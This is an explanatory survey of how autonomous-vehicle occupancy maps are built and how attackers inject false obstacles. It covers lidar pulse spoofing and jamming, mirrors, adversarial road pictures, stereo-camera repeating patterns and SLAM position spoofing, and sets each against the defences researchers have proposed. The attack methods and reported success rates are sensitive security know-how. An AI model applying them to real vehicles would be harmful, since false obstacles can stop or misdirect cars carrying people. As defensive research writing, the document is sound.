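# Defending autonomous vehicle occupancy maps against injected false obstacles

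## What an occupancy map is and how sensor readings fill it

An occupancy map divides the space around a robot or vehicle into cells and stores an estimate of whether each cell contains something. A two-dimensional map, seen from above, is also called an occupancy grid. In an autonomous vehicle, the planner, which is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, uses the map to search for a route through cells that are probably empty and avoids the rest.

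The cells get their values from sensors, which an attacker can spoof by making them report an object that is not there or put a real one in the wrong place. If spoofing turns empty cells into occupied ones, the vehicle may brake, swerve or stay put for a false obstacle. False data in the radio messages that some vehicles exchange can have the same effect. Defences are meant to detect or delete false obstacles, but any of them can delete a real one by mistake. Both the attacks and the defences depend on how a single measurement becomes an occupied cell, and the basic rule for that dates from the 1980s.

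### The sonar problem

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a mobile robot to get around a cluttered room without much computing. Their laboratory's fastest camera-based system needed 30 to 60 seconds for every metre of travel. Polaroid sold an ultrasonic rangefinder, developed for camera autofocus, that seemed likely to produce denser maps with much less computing, but its beam spread over a cone of about 30 degrees. An echo from ten feet away could have come from anywhere on an arc more than five feet long. The measured distance could also be wrong, because sound glancing off a surface often produced a reading near the sensor's maximum range.

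In *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, presented at a robotics conference in March 1985, Moravec and Elfes (1984) divided the floor into a grid and used every sonar reading as evidence about the cells in its beam. Cells nearer than the echo gained evidence of being empty, and cells on the arc at the echo's distance gained weaker evidence of being occupied. Moravec and Elfes had stopped trying to locate objects from single echoes. *Occupancy Grids in 1984*, a Carnegie Mellon University retrospective, describes the change by saying they "mapped locations rather than objects".

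The program handled evidence of empty and occupied space differently because the whole wedge in front of the arc is probably empty, whereas only one point on the arc need be occupied. It reduced a reading's occupied evidence wherever other readings had found empty space, rescaled the remaining evidence to sum to one, and then added it to the map. Combining echoes from different viewpoints in this way trimmed the arcs to fairly sharp outlines.

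Their arithmetic differed from today's. Each cell held two numbers between 0 and 1, one for "empty" and one for "occupied". They combined new evidence *b* with old evidence *a* using the formula *a* + *b* − *ab*, so two pieces of evidence worth 0.5 each gave 0.75. The final map kept the larger of the two numbers, with a minus sign if it was the one for "empty", and used zero for unknown. A few hundred readings produced a map of a thousand square feet that placed objects to within a foot. A robot named Neptune, carrying a ring of 24 sonars, used such maps to cross a cluttered laboratory 30 feet long.

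Elfes (1989), in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, gave the method a probabilistic basis. Each cell is either occupied or empty, and the map stores the probability that it is occupied. That probability starts at 0.5, and each reading updates it according to Bayes' theorem. If a task needs a definite answer, a cell is labeled occupied when the evidence indicates an obstacle, free when it indicates empty space, and unknown when it is insufficient. Elfes's simplest rule labels a cell unknown only when the probability is exactly 0.5, though he suggested that a band of values might work better. He also noted that a planner can skip the labels and compare paths by taking into account the risk in the cells each one crosses.

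### One laser pulse, one line of cells

Most of the work on false obstacles concerns lidar, which measures distance by timing a reflected laser pulse. Each measurement is called a lidar return, and all the returns from a scan form a point cloud. A laser beam is narrow, so the geometry is simpler than with sonar. In the ideal case, which Elfes worked out, the cell where the pulse bounced back has probability 1 of being occupied, and every cell between the sensor and that point has probability 0. Every cell beyond it stays at 0.5, meaning unknown, because the pulse never reached it. For example, a return from a parked truck is the same whether there is a wall or an empty yard behind the truck.

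Real sensors make mistakes, so practical maps use less extreme probabilities. An inverse sensor model converts one measurement into the probability that a cell is occupied. It is called "inverse" because an ordinary sensor model predicts the reading from the position of a wall. In *OctoMap*, Hornung, Wurm and colleagues (2013) described an open-source library for three-dimensional maps. Its inverse sensor model for laser data assigns 0.7 to the cell where the beam ends and 0.4 to each cell the beam crosses. They chose these values by experiment for laser mapping of mostly static places.

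To combine readings, it is easiest to work with odds, the probability of occupied divided by the probability of free. Bayes' theorem then has a simple form:

odds after = odds before × P(reading if occupied) / P(reading if free)

The inverse sensor model supplies something slightly different, namely *p*, the probability of occupied given the reading. Applying Bayes' theorem once more shows that the fraction on the right equals *p*/(1 − *p*) divided by the prior odds, which are the odds before any reading at all. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions:

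**new log-odds = old log-odds + log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − prior log-odds**

The last term is needed because *p* already includes the prior, which would otherwise be counted again with every reading. With a prior of 0.5, the prior log-odds are zero, so the term is zero too.

Take one cell that starts at 0.5, and let two beams end in it and a third pass through. With natural logarithms and the OctoMap values, it goes like this:

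| Reading | Change in log-odds | Log-odds after | Probability of occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| beam ends here (*p* = 0.7) | +0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| beam ends here (*p* = 0.7) | +0.85 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| beam passes through (*p* = 0.4) | −0.41 | 1.29 | 0.78 |

A pass-through carries only about half the weight of a hit, which affects how long a false cell persists. Other design choices also favor marking cells as occupied. If one beam ends in a cell and others cross it during the same sweep of the scanner, OctoMap counts the hit and ignores the crossings. Hornung and colleagues chose this rule because a scanner viewing a floor at a shallow angle would otherwise erase parts of the surface it had just mapped. When a planner uses coarser cells, OctoMap gives each one the highest value among the eight smaller cells inside it, so a large cell counts as occupied if any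 part of it does.

Driving software shows a similar preference. TIER IV's *pointcloud based occupancy grid map*, a component for the open-source driving system Autoware, sorts lidar points by direction and fills the cells along each direction in three steps. It marks everything out to the farthest point as free, then marks the space behind each obstacle point as unknown once past a set margin, and finally marks the obstacle points as occupied. If two obstacle points lie closer together than the margin, it marks the gap between them as occupied too. A Bayes filter then combines the result with the previous grid, and cells that no sensor observes drift back toward an occupancy probability of 0.5.

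All of these choices make sense when errors are accidental, since missing a real obstacle is worse than mapping a false one. They also lower the number of false returns an attacker needs. Under the OctoMap rule, one false return in a cell outweighs every genuine beam that crosses it in that sweep.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The update formula gives the right probability only under certain conditions, and an attacker can break each of them.

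The update assumes that no one has tampered with the readings. The figure of 0.7 allows for ordinary errors such as stray reflections. An attacker who injects false returns raises the true error rate, but the software still uses 0.7. Even if nine out of ten returns from a patch of road were false, two returns would still raise a cell's occupancy probability to 0.84.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it treats each reading as fresh evidence. Ten false returns from one spoofing device share a cause and should count roughly as one, but the formula adds 0.85 ten times and arrives at a probability above 0.999. (OctoMap caps the value at 0.97, for reasons unrelated to attackers.) Repeated errors caused trouble long before spoofing was a concern. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Grid Sensor Models*, the sonar method "failed dramatically" in smooth-walled areas,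 where sound bounced several times before returning. Such a wall can repeatedly produce the same wrong distance, so that more readings strengthen the error. The laboratory learned better evidence patterns by comparing the robot's maps with a hand-made ideal map of a training area. This approach suits a building, where the walls keep causing the same errors, but it is much less promising against an attacker who can change the errors.

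Elfes simplified the calculation by estimating each cell separately from its neighbours, and noted that methods without this simplification need more computation. As a result, the update does not check whether a group of occupied cells could belong to a physical object. Cells that form an impossible outline, or have no shadow behind them, gain log-odds at the same rate as cells on a real car.

Finally, the formula assumes that the vehicle's position is known. The University of Washington's *Mapping*, a set of lecture slides on the method, lists this among the key assumptions. Ranges are measured relative to the sensor, so an error in the vehicle's estimated position or heading puts accurate measurements in the wrong cells. A heading error of one degree moves a point 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. That is nearly two cells in Autoware, where cells of the combined grid measure half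 a metre by default.

### Moving objects and learned maps

The same slides list one more assumption, that the world is static, which is false on a road. A fast car may leave a cell before enough evidence has built up there. According to TIER IV's documentation, its grid has no special support for moving objects. Meyer-Delius, Beinhofer and Burgard, in *Grid-Based Models for Dynamic Environments*, gave each cell its own probabilities of changing between occupied and free. They used a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking a state that can be observed only indirectly. Other grids store each cell's motion as well as its occupancy. The survey *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cites MotionNet, a neural network that predicts how far the contents of each cell will move in the near future.

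Shi and colleagues describe how occupancy maps developed from flat grids to three-dimensional ones and then to forecasts of future occupancy, as neural networks replaced the hand-written update. The networks can work from camera images alone. After Tesla described its occupancy network, researchers built public benchmarks for the task. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, built two from existing driving datasets. The task is to label every voxel (a three-dimensional cell) around the car as free, occupied or unobserved, and to name what fills the occupied ones, with a catch-all class for objects outside the usual categories. In the version derived from the nuScenes dataset, 640,000 voxels, each 40 centimetres across, cover an area of 80 by 80 metres.

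The newer method still relies on the older one for its correct labels. People cannot label voxels reliably from photographs, so Tian and colleagues generated the labels from lidar by tracing a ray from the sensor to each point. They labeled a voxel occupied if it reflected a beam, free if a beam passed through it, and unobserved if no beam reached it.

Camera-based prediction still has trouble with geometry. *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) lists occlusion, ambiguous depth and projection errors as weaknesses, worst near object boundaries. To reduce them, it trains several prediction heads, each on features disturbed to a different degree, and averages the results. The disturbances imitate natural ambiguity in the images, so the work does not directly address deliberate attacks.

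In a log-odds grid, a defender can trace an occupied cell back to the sensor returns that filled it and subtract their contribution. A network that replaces the log-odds formula provides no such record, so a defence has to act on either the network's inputs or its outputs.

### From the map to the planner

A planner usually works on a cost map rather than the raw grid. Each cell in a cost map holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The software builds the map by combining several layers, typically the obstacles known in advance, the obstacles that sensors have just detected, and a buffer around both. The buffer allows for the vehicle's size. If it extends every obstacle by half the vehicle's width, the planner can treat the vehicle as a point and only has to keep that point out of the enlarged areas. Outside those areas, the numbers usually decrease with distance, so that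 paths keep some clearance.

Enlargement can make a small false obstacle block a whole lane. A car 2 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide must keep its centre within 75 centimetres of the middle to stay in the lane. If a single cell half a metre across is marked occupied in the middle of the lane, enlargement adds a metre on each side. The car's centre is then blocked from a strip 2.5 metres wide, which leaves no room to pass within the lane.

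Designers differ on how strongly a planner should avoid unknown cells. Hornung and colleagues write that a robot must avoid unmapped areas, since it can plan collision-free paths only through space that its sensors have found free. A road vehicle always has blind spots and can hardly treat them all as obstacles. In *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Chen, Zou and colleagues trained a network to predict a map of risk instead of occupancy alone. On its scale from 0 to 1, hidden cells get 0.05, road markings 0.1, fixed obstacles between 0.2 and 0.7, and moving objects between 0.5 and 1. When they added this map to an existing planning network's usual object and lane information, the collision rate on nuScenes data fell by 35.0% under one common scoring method and by 52.9% under another.

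Chen and colleagues added the dense map because a list of objects leaves things out. The list comes from a detector, which is software (usually a neural network) that finds and labels objects such as cars in sensor data. Detectors do poorly on things unlike their training examples, such as the overturned vehicles, gravel and two-section trailers that Shi and colleagues mention. A grid can mark space as occupied without identifying what fills it. This improves safety but also helps an attacker, because a false obstacle doesn't have to resemble a car or a pedestrian and only has to produce evidence that the space is filled.

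Many vehicles use both an occupancy grid and a list of objects. *Self-Driving Cars*, a survey by Badue, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), describes the usual division of the software into perception and decision making, with the mapping of static obstacles and the tracking of moving ones as separate parts of perception. Autoware's reference design follows this pattern. Sensor data first go through obstacle segmentation, which picks out the points belonging to things the vehicle should avoid. Those points feed both the object recognition software and the occupancy grid. The planner receives the list of moving objects, the obstacle points and the grid. According to Autoware, the obstacle points cover things such as construction cones, while the grid mainly shows blind spots from which something might emerge.

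A false obstacle is a group of cells that an attack has caused to be marked occupied although nothing is there. Some papers call it a "phantom" or "ghost". In a design like Autoware's, the same false returns can reach the planner by more than one path, so erasing them from the grid still leaves them among the obstacle points. A defence that deletes suspicious returns before the data splits into those paths covers all of them, but its mistakes also affect all of them. False removal is when a defence deletes a real obstacle or measurements from it. If it deletes a pedestrian's returns before the split, the pedestrian will be missing from the object list, the obstacle points and the grid.

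## How false obstacles get into the map

A false obstacle can come from a laser pulse, a mirror, a picture on the road, a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own position or a radio message from another car. These routes differ in what the attacker must know and where they must be, and they cause different errors in the map. Laser injection can put a wall of occupied cells across an empty lane. A position error moves a real parked car into the vehicle's path on the map, and a defence that deleted the car would make matters worse.

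### Laser pulses that pass for echoes

If a pulse from another source reaches a lidar's receiver and is stronger than the genuine echo, the sensor times that pulse instead and reports a point at the distance implied by its delay. The sensor still takes the point's direction from where it was aimed at that moment, so an attacker can move a point nearer or farther along a beam but not sideways.

Each false return adds evidence of an obstacle where the beam seems to end and replaces the measurement the beam would otherwise have made. A false wall ten metres ahead therefore hides whatever stands behind it. A false point beyond a real object is more dangerous, because the update then treats the real object's cells as space the beam passed through.

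Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, trace the method back to 2015, when Petit and colleagues recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back to it. This produced at least 200 false points, but only in the direction of the attacker's device and no nearer than it. In 2017, Shin and colleagues made points appear closer than the attacker by predicting when the sensor would fire next, so that a false pulse could arrive before any echo from the attacker's position. They produced about ten points on a stand-alone sensor. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists the countermeasures Shin and colleagues proposed, including firing pulses in random directions and randomising the pulses' shape.

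In 2019 Cao and colleagues raised the number of injected points to 60, but found that neural-network detectors ignored most crude clusters of points. They therefore computed an arrangement of points that exploited a weakness in the detector, and reported a success rate of 75%. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), the resulting false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun and colleagues could reliably inject up to 200 points and no longer needed to know how the detector worked.

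All of these numbers are far below those for a real car, which at close range fills about 15 degrees of the view with roughly 2,000 points, so the attackers needed a weakness in the detector. An occupancy grid is easier to fill. In OctoMap, two returns in a cell are strong evidence that it is occupied, so even the ten points of 2017 could in principle have filled five cells, although a filter that discards isolated points would probably have removed some of them. Success rates against detectors are therefore a poor guide to how well a grid would have resisted the same attacks.

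### Why newer sensors resist a chosen shape

Almost all of this early work used one sensor, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, six of them from a newer generation. On the VLP-16, their improved equipment injected more than 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees from up to ten metres away, enough to form a recognisable car or person. Individual points were off their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. On a grid with half-metre cells, these errors would blur the shape's edges but leave most of it in place.

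They couldn't repeat this on any other sensor. The VLP-32c, also an older model, fires two lasers at once, so every false pulse produced a pair of points at the same distance. The newer sensors each have one of two features that make it virtually impossible to inject a chosen shape.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between lidar pulses, which stops an attacker who can't predict the next pulse from choosing how far away a false point appears. The sensor calculates distance from the time light takes to travel out and back, so a false pulse that arrives ten nanoseconds early or late moves the point by 1.5 metres.

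Pulse fingerprinting helps a sensor distinguish its own echoes from injected pulses. The Hesai XT32, the only sensor in the study with fingerprinting, appears to send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and reject echoes with the wrong gap. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can match it only by chance.

Manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, and neither keeps false points out completely. When Sato and colleagues fired at the newer sensors without any attempt at timing, the Livox Horizon reported about 19,000 false points, the RoboSense Helios about 3,200 and the XT32 113. (The Ouster OS1-32 reported only 28, but it uses an unusual wavelength that the attack laser didn't match, so the low figure isn't evidence for its timing randomisation.)

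If a sensor randomises its timing, the false points lie at random distances along their beams and would look like speckle in a map. A cell that one scan marks as occupied gets no support from the next, and any beam that crosses it lowers its occupancy value. But the genuine returns from that part of the view are missing, so real obstacles there also stop gaining evidence.

Sato and colleagues tested detectors on such data by simulating a false car with the errors they had measured. Without randomisation, five detector designs trained on the same dataset reported the car in 80% to 100% of cases. With randomisation, their average rates fell to between 16% and 34%. But when one of those designs was retrained on a different dataset, nuScenes, it reported the car every time, however strong the randomisation. Fingerprinting at its current strength lowered the attack's success rate by only 3% on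 average, because the hundred or so false points that still get through resemble a sparse car.

Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses per measurement. This would require more laser light, which can endanger people's eyes, or shorten the range if the manufacturer spreads the same power over more pulses. Even so, the newer sensors have made the attack much harder. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, concludes that creating a false object within five metres of the vehicle remains difficult against a modern lidar and a robust detector.

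Attackers can also use radio-frequency energy instead of laser light. *PhantomLiDAR*, presented in 2025, describes how this energy can interfere with a lidar by coupling into its receiving circuit and other internal parts.

### Laser injection at road speed

Until 2025, nobody had shown laser spoofing against a car at normal driving speed. The fastest earlier target moved at 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested a roadside device that automatically follows a lidar. They used it on a private road against a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

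For injection they chose the VLP-32c, whose firing pattern is predictable, and tried to keep a false wall at a fixed place in front of the car. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, the sensor reported about 1,000 false points on average, spread over 10.4 degrees. At 25 metres, that spread makes a wall about 4.5 metres wide, enough to block a lane. The distance matters because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

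Over the last ten metres, the false wall shrank to an average of 410 points across 4.7 degrees, which is less than half a metre wide at a distance of five metres. A real wall fills more of the view as a car approaches, so a defender could look for obstacles that fill less of it.

The same team ran a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on its own perception. A small experimental vehicle running an older version of Autoware drove at 15 km/h, the most the test road allowed. It stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Its software found obstacles by grouping points that lay close together rather than using a neural network, so the result applies more readily to occupancy grids than to vehicles that depend on trained detectors.

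In road tests on newer sensors, the attacks only hid real objects. Sato and colleagues flooded a Livox Horizon with pulses, which hid a pedestrian at the roadside in at least 96% of frames until the car, travelling at 60 km/h, was 20 metres away. A refined version also worked against a fingerprinting sensor, though less reliably at short range. All the tests took place on a straight, flat road, with the attack device two metres from the lane and the lidar's height known in advance. Commercial robotaxis may have protections that nobody outside the companies has tested.

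Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that the genuine echo still reaches the receiver during flooding, usually as a weaker peak beside the false ones. The sensor picks the strongest peak and discards the rest of the recorded signal, called the waveform, but Yoshida and colleagues kept it.

Many lidars record on several receivers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses, whereas genuine echoes differ depending on what each beam hit. Yoshida and colleagues trained a network on simulated waveforms to mark the false pulses, then removed them and looked for the strongest remaining peak. On a near-production lidar, the method recovered 92% of the vehicles that flooding had hidden in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes. Simply cancelling every pulse the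 receivers shared left some false pulses behind and introduced many errors.

*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also uses waveforms, but to detect that an attack is under way. Most sensors output only finished points, and neither method can run on those, so for now both are options more for lidar manufacturers than for driving software developers.

### Mirrors

A mirror needs no laser of its own. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, work out what happens when a lidar beam strikes a flat mirror, bounces onto some other object and returns by the same route. The sensor has no way of measuring the bend, so it reports the length of the folded path as if the path were straight:

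**measured range = distance from lidar to mirror + distance from mirror to object**

Suppose a lidar beam reflects off a mirror 10 metres away and travels another 6 metres to a parked van. The sensor records a point 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where the van's mirror image lies behind the glass. The grid marks the cell at 16 metres as occupied and the cells in front of it as free, including the one containing the mirror.

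A flat mirror creates a coherent false obstacle. It preserves shape, so the points from a reflected van form the outline of a van with left and right swapped. The image of a stationary object also stays in place while the autonomous vehicle moves, so successive scans add evidence to the same cells. If the mirror reflects the approaching vehicle itself, the image moves when the vehicle does.

The main limit is the size of the mirror, which acts like a window. With a mirror half a metre wide at 10 metres, the lidar in this example can detect a strip of the van about 80 centimetres wide. The image disappears once the vehicle has moved far enough that the line of sight misses the mirror.

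Timing randomisation and fingerprints don't help against this attack, because the returning pulse is the sensor's own. Yahia and colleagues used an Ouster OS1-128, which is related to the OS1-32, a sensor that Sato and colleagues list as having randomised timing. The attacker has to reach the roadside beforehand and know roughly where vehicles will drive, but needs no electronics and no access to the vehicle's software. In tests on a real vehicle running Autoware, the false points reached the occupancy grid and affected the driving.

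### Pictures on the road surface

Vehicles that rely on cameras infer distance from images, and an image on flat ground can imitate the visual signs of a solid object. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (AAAI 2026), Wang, He and colleagues generated pictures that look like ordinary road surface to a person but cause camera-based detectors to report a car. Earlier pictures of this kind were garish enough that a human driver would have noticed them.

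They first inserted the pictures digitally into scenes from nuScenes, 7 to 10 metres from the vehicle, and tested six detectors on them. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the picture's centre.

| What lay on the road | Success rate across the six detectors |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.2–1.5% |
| random pattern | 1.4–8.0% |
| photograph of a real vehicle | 6.3–45.1% |
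| road-like attack picture | 37.3–62.6% |

Nobody had optimised the photograph to deceive any detector, so its result suggests that part of the weakness lies in how these detectors judge whether an object has height.

The attack depends on knowledge that an outsider may not have. Wang and colleagues had full access to each detector while generating the attack pictures, and they adapted each picture to the scene where it would lie. Without that adaptation, the success rate against one detector fell from 62.6% to 23.4%.

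The physical test used a detector trained for the test camera and one picture printed on cheap banner fabric. The detector produced a false object in 49.4% of frames in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Its output was not used to drive a vehicle.

Distance also limits the attack, which works best at 9 to 10 metres and weakens beyond that as the picture shrinks in the camera's view. A car at 60 km/h crosses the stretch from 10 to 7 metres in 0.18 seconds, or about two frames at ten frames per second. Wang and colleagues expect a driving system to dismiss as noise an object that appears in only one or two frames. At 15 km/h, crossing the same stretch takes about seven frames, so slow traffic is the more plausible target.

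A false detection of this kind enters the vehicle's object list. Networks that predict occupancy from camera images may share the weakness, but Wang and colleagues attacked only detectors. Retraining the detectors on examples of the attack helped somewhat, but after two extra rounds, about 20% of the road-like pictures still caused false detections, compared with less than 2% for an older picture that always looked the same. Other changes to camera images can create false road boundaries instead of false cars.

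### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same detail in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, an amount called the disparity. Near objects shift more than distant ones:

**depth = focal length × distance between the lenses / disparity**

This works as long as the software matches the right details. The stripes on a striped surface look alike, and matching the wrong one gives the wrong disparity. Suppose an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. A mismatch that adds 10 pixels makes the object appear about 13 metres away, and one that subtracts 10 pixels makes it appear 40 metres away.

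Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can precisely control this error with simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how the cameras are calibrated, and found it in two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with lidar. On the ZED2, a commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 12 metres closer or 20 metres farther away.

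In real driving, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. In one scenario from the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. The attacker needs a view of a surface that the camera will also see, and a small pattern can be enough. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker.

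The map shows a real object, the vehicle ahead, in the wrong place. It marks empty cells in front of that vehicle as occupied, which creates a false obstacle. If a defence clears those cells without restoring the correct depth, the vehicle disappears from the map, resulting in a false removal.

Existing defences failed against the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress the discrepancies. If several matches score almost equally well, the depth is ambiguous. According to the University of Florida, this change to the traditional algorithms detects such patterns and keeps the software from selecting a wrong depth. Because it addresses the cause of the error, it should also help with ordinary fences.

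### Real obstacles in the wrong cells

The map update treats the vehicle's estimated position as correct, so an attacker can also target the software that estimates it. Many robots and some vehicles estimate their position by scan matching, which aligns each new lidar scan with the previous one, or with a map, and treats the shift between them as the vehicle's own movement. Software that builds a map and locates the vehicle in it at the same time is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). False points can skew the scan alignment, and the resulting position error affects where every obstacle in view is placed on the map.

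Attackers may be able to corrupt a map even when they can't control where the false points appear, as with newer sensors. Fukunaga and Sugawara tested this case in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM* (2024). They measured how many points such an attacker could inject outdoors and found that the number halves about every 11 metres. They then simulated a one-second attack, during which the vehicle drove five metres. The map tilted by 5 degrees, which turned a downhill slope into an uphill one. The position estimate kept drifting after the laser stopped and was 5 metres off to the side after 125 metres. However, the simulated vehicle used only lidar to find its position, with no satellite or inertial data to correct it.

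*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on the positioning of a lidar-equipped robot during long-distance travel. The attack was guided by a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing, and it worked best where there were few walls or corners to align. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) investigated whether surroundings with many such features protect a vehicle. They shaped the false points so that they all pulled the alignment in the same direction, and moved them over time so that the error kept growing.

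In simulations at 100 locations on each of three courses, with three different SLAM programs, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a false wall that stayed still. In indoor tests with real equipment, the success rate was close to 100%. Much smaller errors are also dangerous. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 29 centimetres can be enough to take a vehicle out of its lane on an ordinary road.

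The attacker needs a single roadside device, the vehicle's route and the specifications of its lidar. The indoor tests used a VLP-16 on a mobile sensor rig. Nagata and colleagues expect randomised timing and fingerprints to limit the attack, so the strongest result applies to older sensors. The evidence that random points are enough comes from a simulated vehicle without the usual backup.

Their defence, ISD-SLAM, relies on sensors that a laser can't reach. Inertial sensors and wheel rotation also give an estimate of the vehicle's movement, and the defence compares it with the one from scan matching. It adds up the disagreement in direction and in speed:

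***D* = *w*₁ × direction error + *w*₂ × speed error**

If *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores scan matching and navigates by its inertial sensors. When the attack ends, the software restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one. On two test courses, 96% of the alarms were correct and the method caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing.

This defence is comparatively safe because a false alarm deletes no obstacles and only makes the vehicle less accurate for a while. But the vehicle can't rely on it for long, because Fukunaga and Sugawara put the error of even a highly accurate inertial unit at about 2 metres after 30 seconds, far more than a lane allows. Nagata and colleagues also found the two weights hard to set for a route they hadn't seen in advance. The defence protects only the position estimate, so the false points stay in the scan and fill cells like any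 other returns unless something else removes them.

### False reports from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data, features or detections by radio so that each can detect more than it could alone. Anyone who can send messages that the other vehicles accept can fabricate an obstacle without interfering with the target vehicle's sensors.

The table compares the routes. "Persistence" is how long the false evidence keeps arriving in the same cells, and "coherence" is how closely it resembles one solid object.

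| Route | Access | Persistence | Coherence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser injection, older lidar | Line of sight; predictable firing pattern | While the device stays on target | High; the attacker chooses the shape | Car at 60 km/h; closed-loop test at 15 km/h (Sato and colleagues) |
| Untimed laser pulses, newer lidar | Line of sight | Low; points move with every scan | Low; distances are random | Real sensors; effect on detectors simulated (Sato and colleagues) |
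| Mirror | Roadside, before the vehicle arrives | While the mirror is in line; steady if the reflected object is still | High; a true mirror image | Real lidar; vehicle running Autoware (Yahia and colleagues) |
| Picture on the road | Road surface; the detector's internals; images of the scene | Best at 9–10 metres; varies by frame | One reported car, often up to 2 metres off | Printed picture, 19.5–49.4% of frames; no driving test (Wang and colleagues) |
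| Repeating pattern, stereo camera | A surface in the camera's view | Half a second was enough for emergency braking | High; a real surface at the wrong depth | Two commercial cameras; real vehicle; simulation to 40 km/h (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) |
| Position error | Line of sight; route; lidar type | Can outlast the attack | High; all surroundings shift together | Simulation; indoor sensor rig (Nagata and colleagues) |
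| False message | Ability to send accepted messages | While messages continue | As high as the sender makes it | Depends on what the vehicles share and how they check it |

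## What false obstacles make the planner do

A false obstacle can stop a vehicle, make it take a longer route or have no effect. The outcome depends mainly on where the obstacle appears, how close it is to the vehicle and how long it lasts.

### How a planner uses the map

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes planning software as three layers. Route planning chooses the roads, behavioural planning decides when to stop, go or change lanes, and local planning works out the exact path. False obstacles disrupt behavioural and local planning, where the software checks for collisions, searches for a path and sets the speed.

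To check for collisions, the planner places the vehicle's footprint (its outline seen from above) at successive points along a possible path. If the footprint covers even one occupied cell at any point, the planner rejects the path. Occupied cells elsewhere don't affect the check, however many there are.

The planner also needs a way to find paths worth checking. A common search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which explores outward from the vehicle and always continues from the cell with the lowest value of *f*:

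***f* = *g* + *h***

Here *g* is the cost of getting from the start to the cell, and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. As long as *h* never overestimates, A* finds the lowest-cost path on the map. If an attacker blocks that path, A* returns the lowest-cost path that remains. The detour therefore adds the difference in cost between the two paths, however many cells the false obstacle fills.

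Speed depends mostly on the nearest obstacle ahead. Many emergency braking systems calculate the time to collision, the distance to that obstacle divided by the speed at which the vehicle is approaching it. Anything hidden behind the nearest obstacle doesn't affect the calculation. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a system that brakes hard when this time falls below 1.2 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), that system would brake hard for a stationary obstacle less than 12 metres away.

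### A few cells in the wrong place

Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz, a tool that finds situations where a planner is too cautious. They started from rules that most drivers would accept, for example that an object entirely off the road is no reason to stop in an empty lane. PlanFuzz placed objects around a simulated vehicle without breaking these rules and measured how close the planning code came to giving up its manoeuvre. It then kept adjusting the arrangements that came closest.

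Wan and colleagues started from 11,912 simulated situations and found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Eight of the flaws could keep a vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop.

One flaw was in Apollo's check that a lane is wide enough to drive through. The software kept 0.4 metres clear of every stationary obstacle, including those outside the lane. Suppose a narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide and a cardboard box stands just outside each edge. The space left for the vehicle is:

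**2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres**

Apollo's default vehicle is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle would stop and stay there.

Small changes to the scene would let the vehicle pass. With only one of the boxes, 2.3 metres remain, which is enough. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the vehicle can pass both boxes. Even a long row of boxes has no effect if it is more than 0.4 metres outside the lane.

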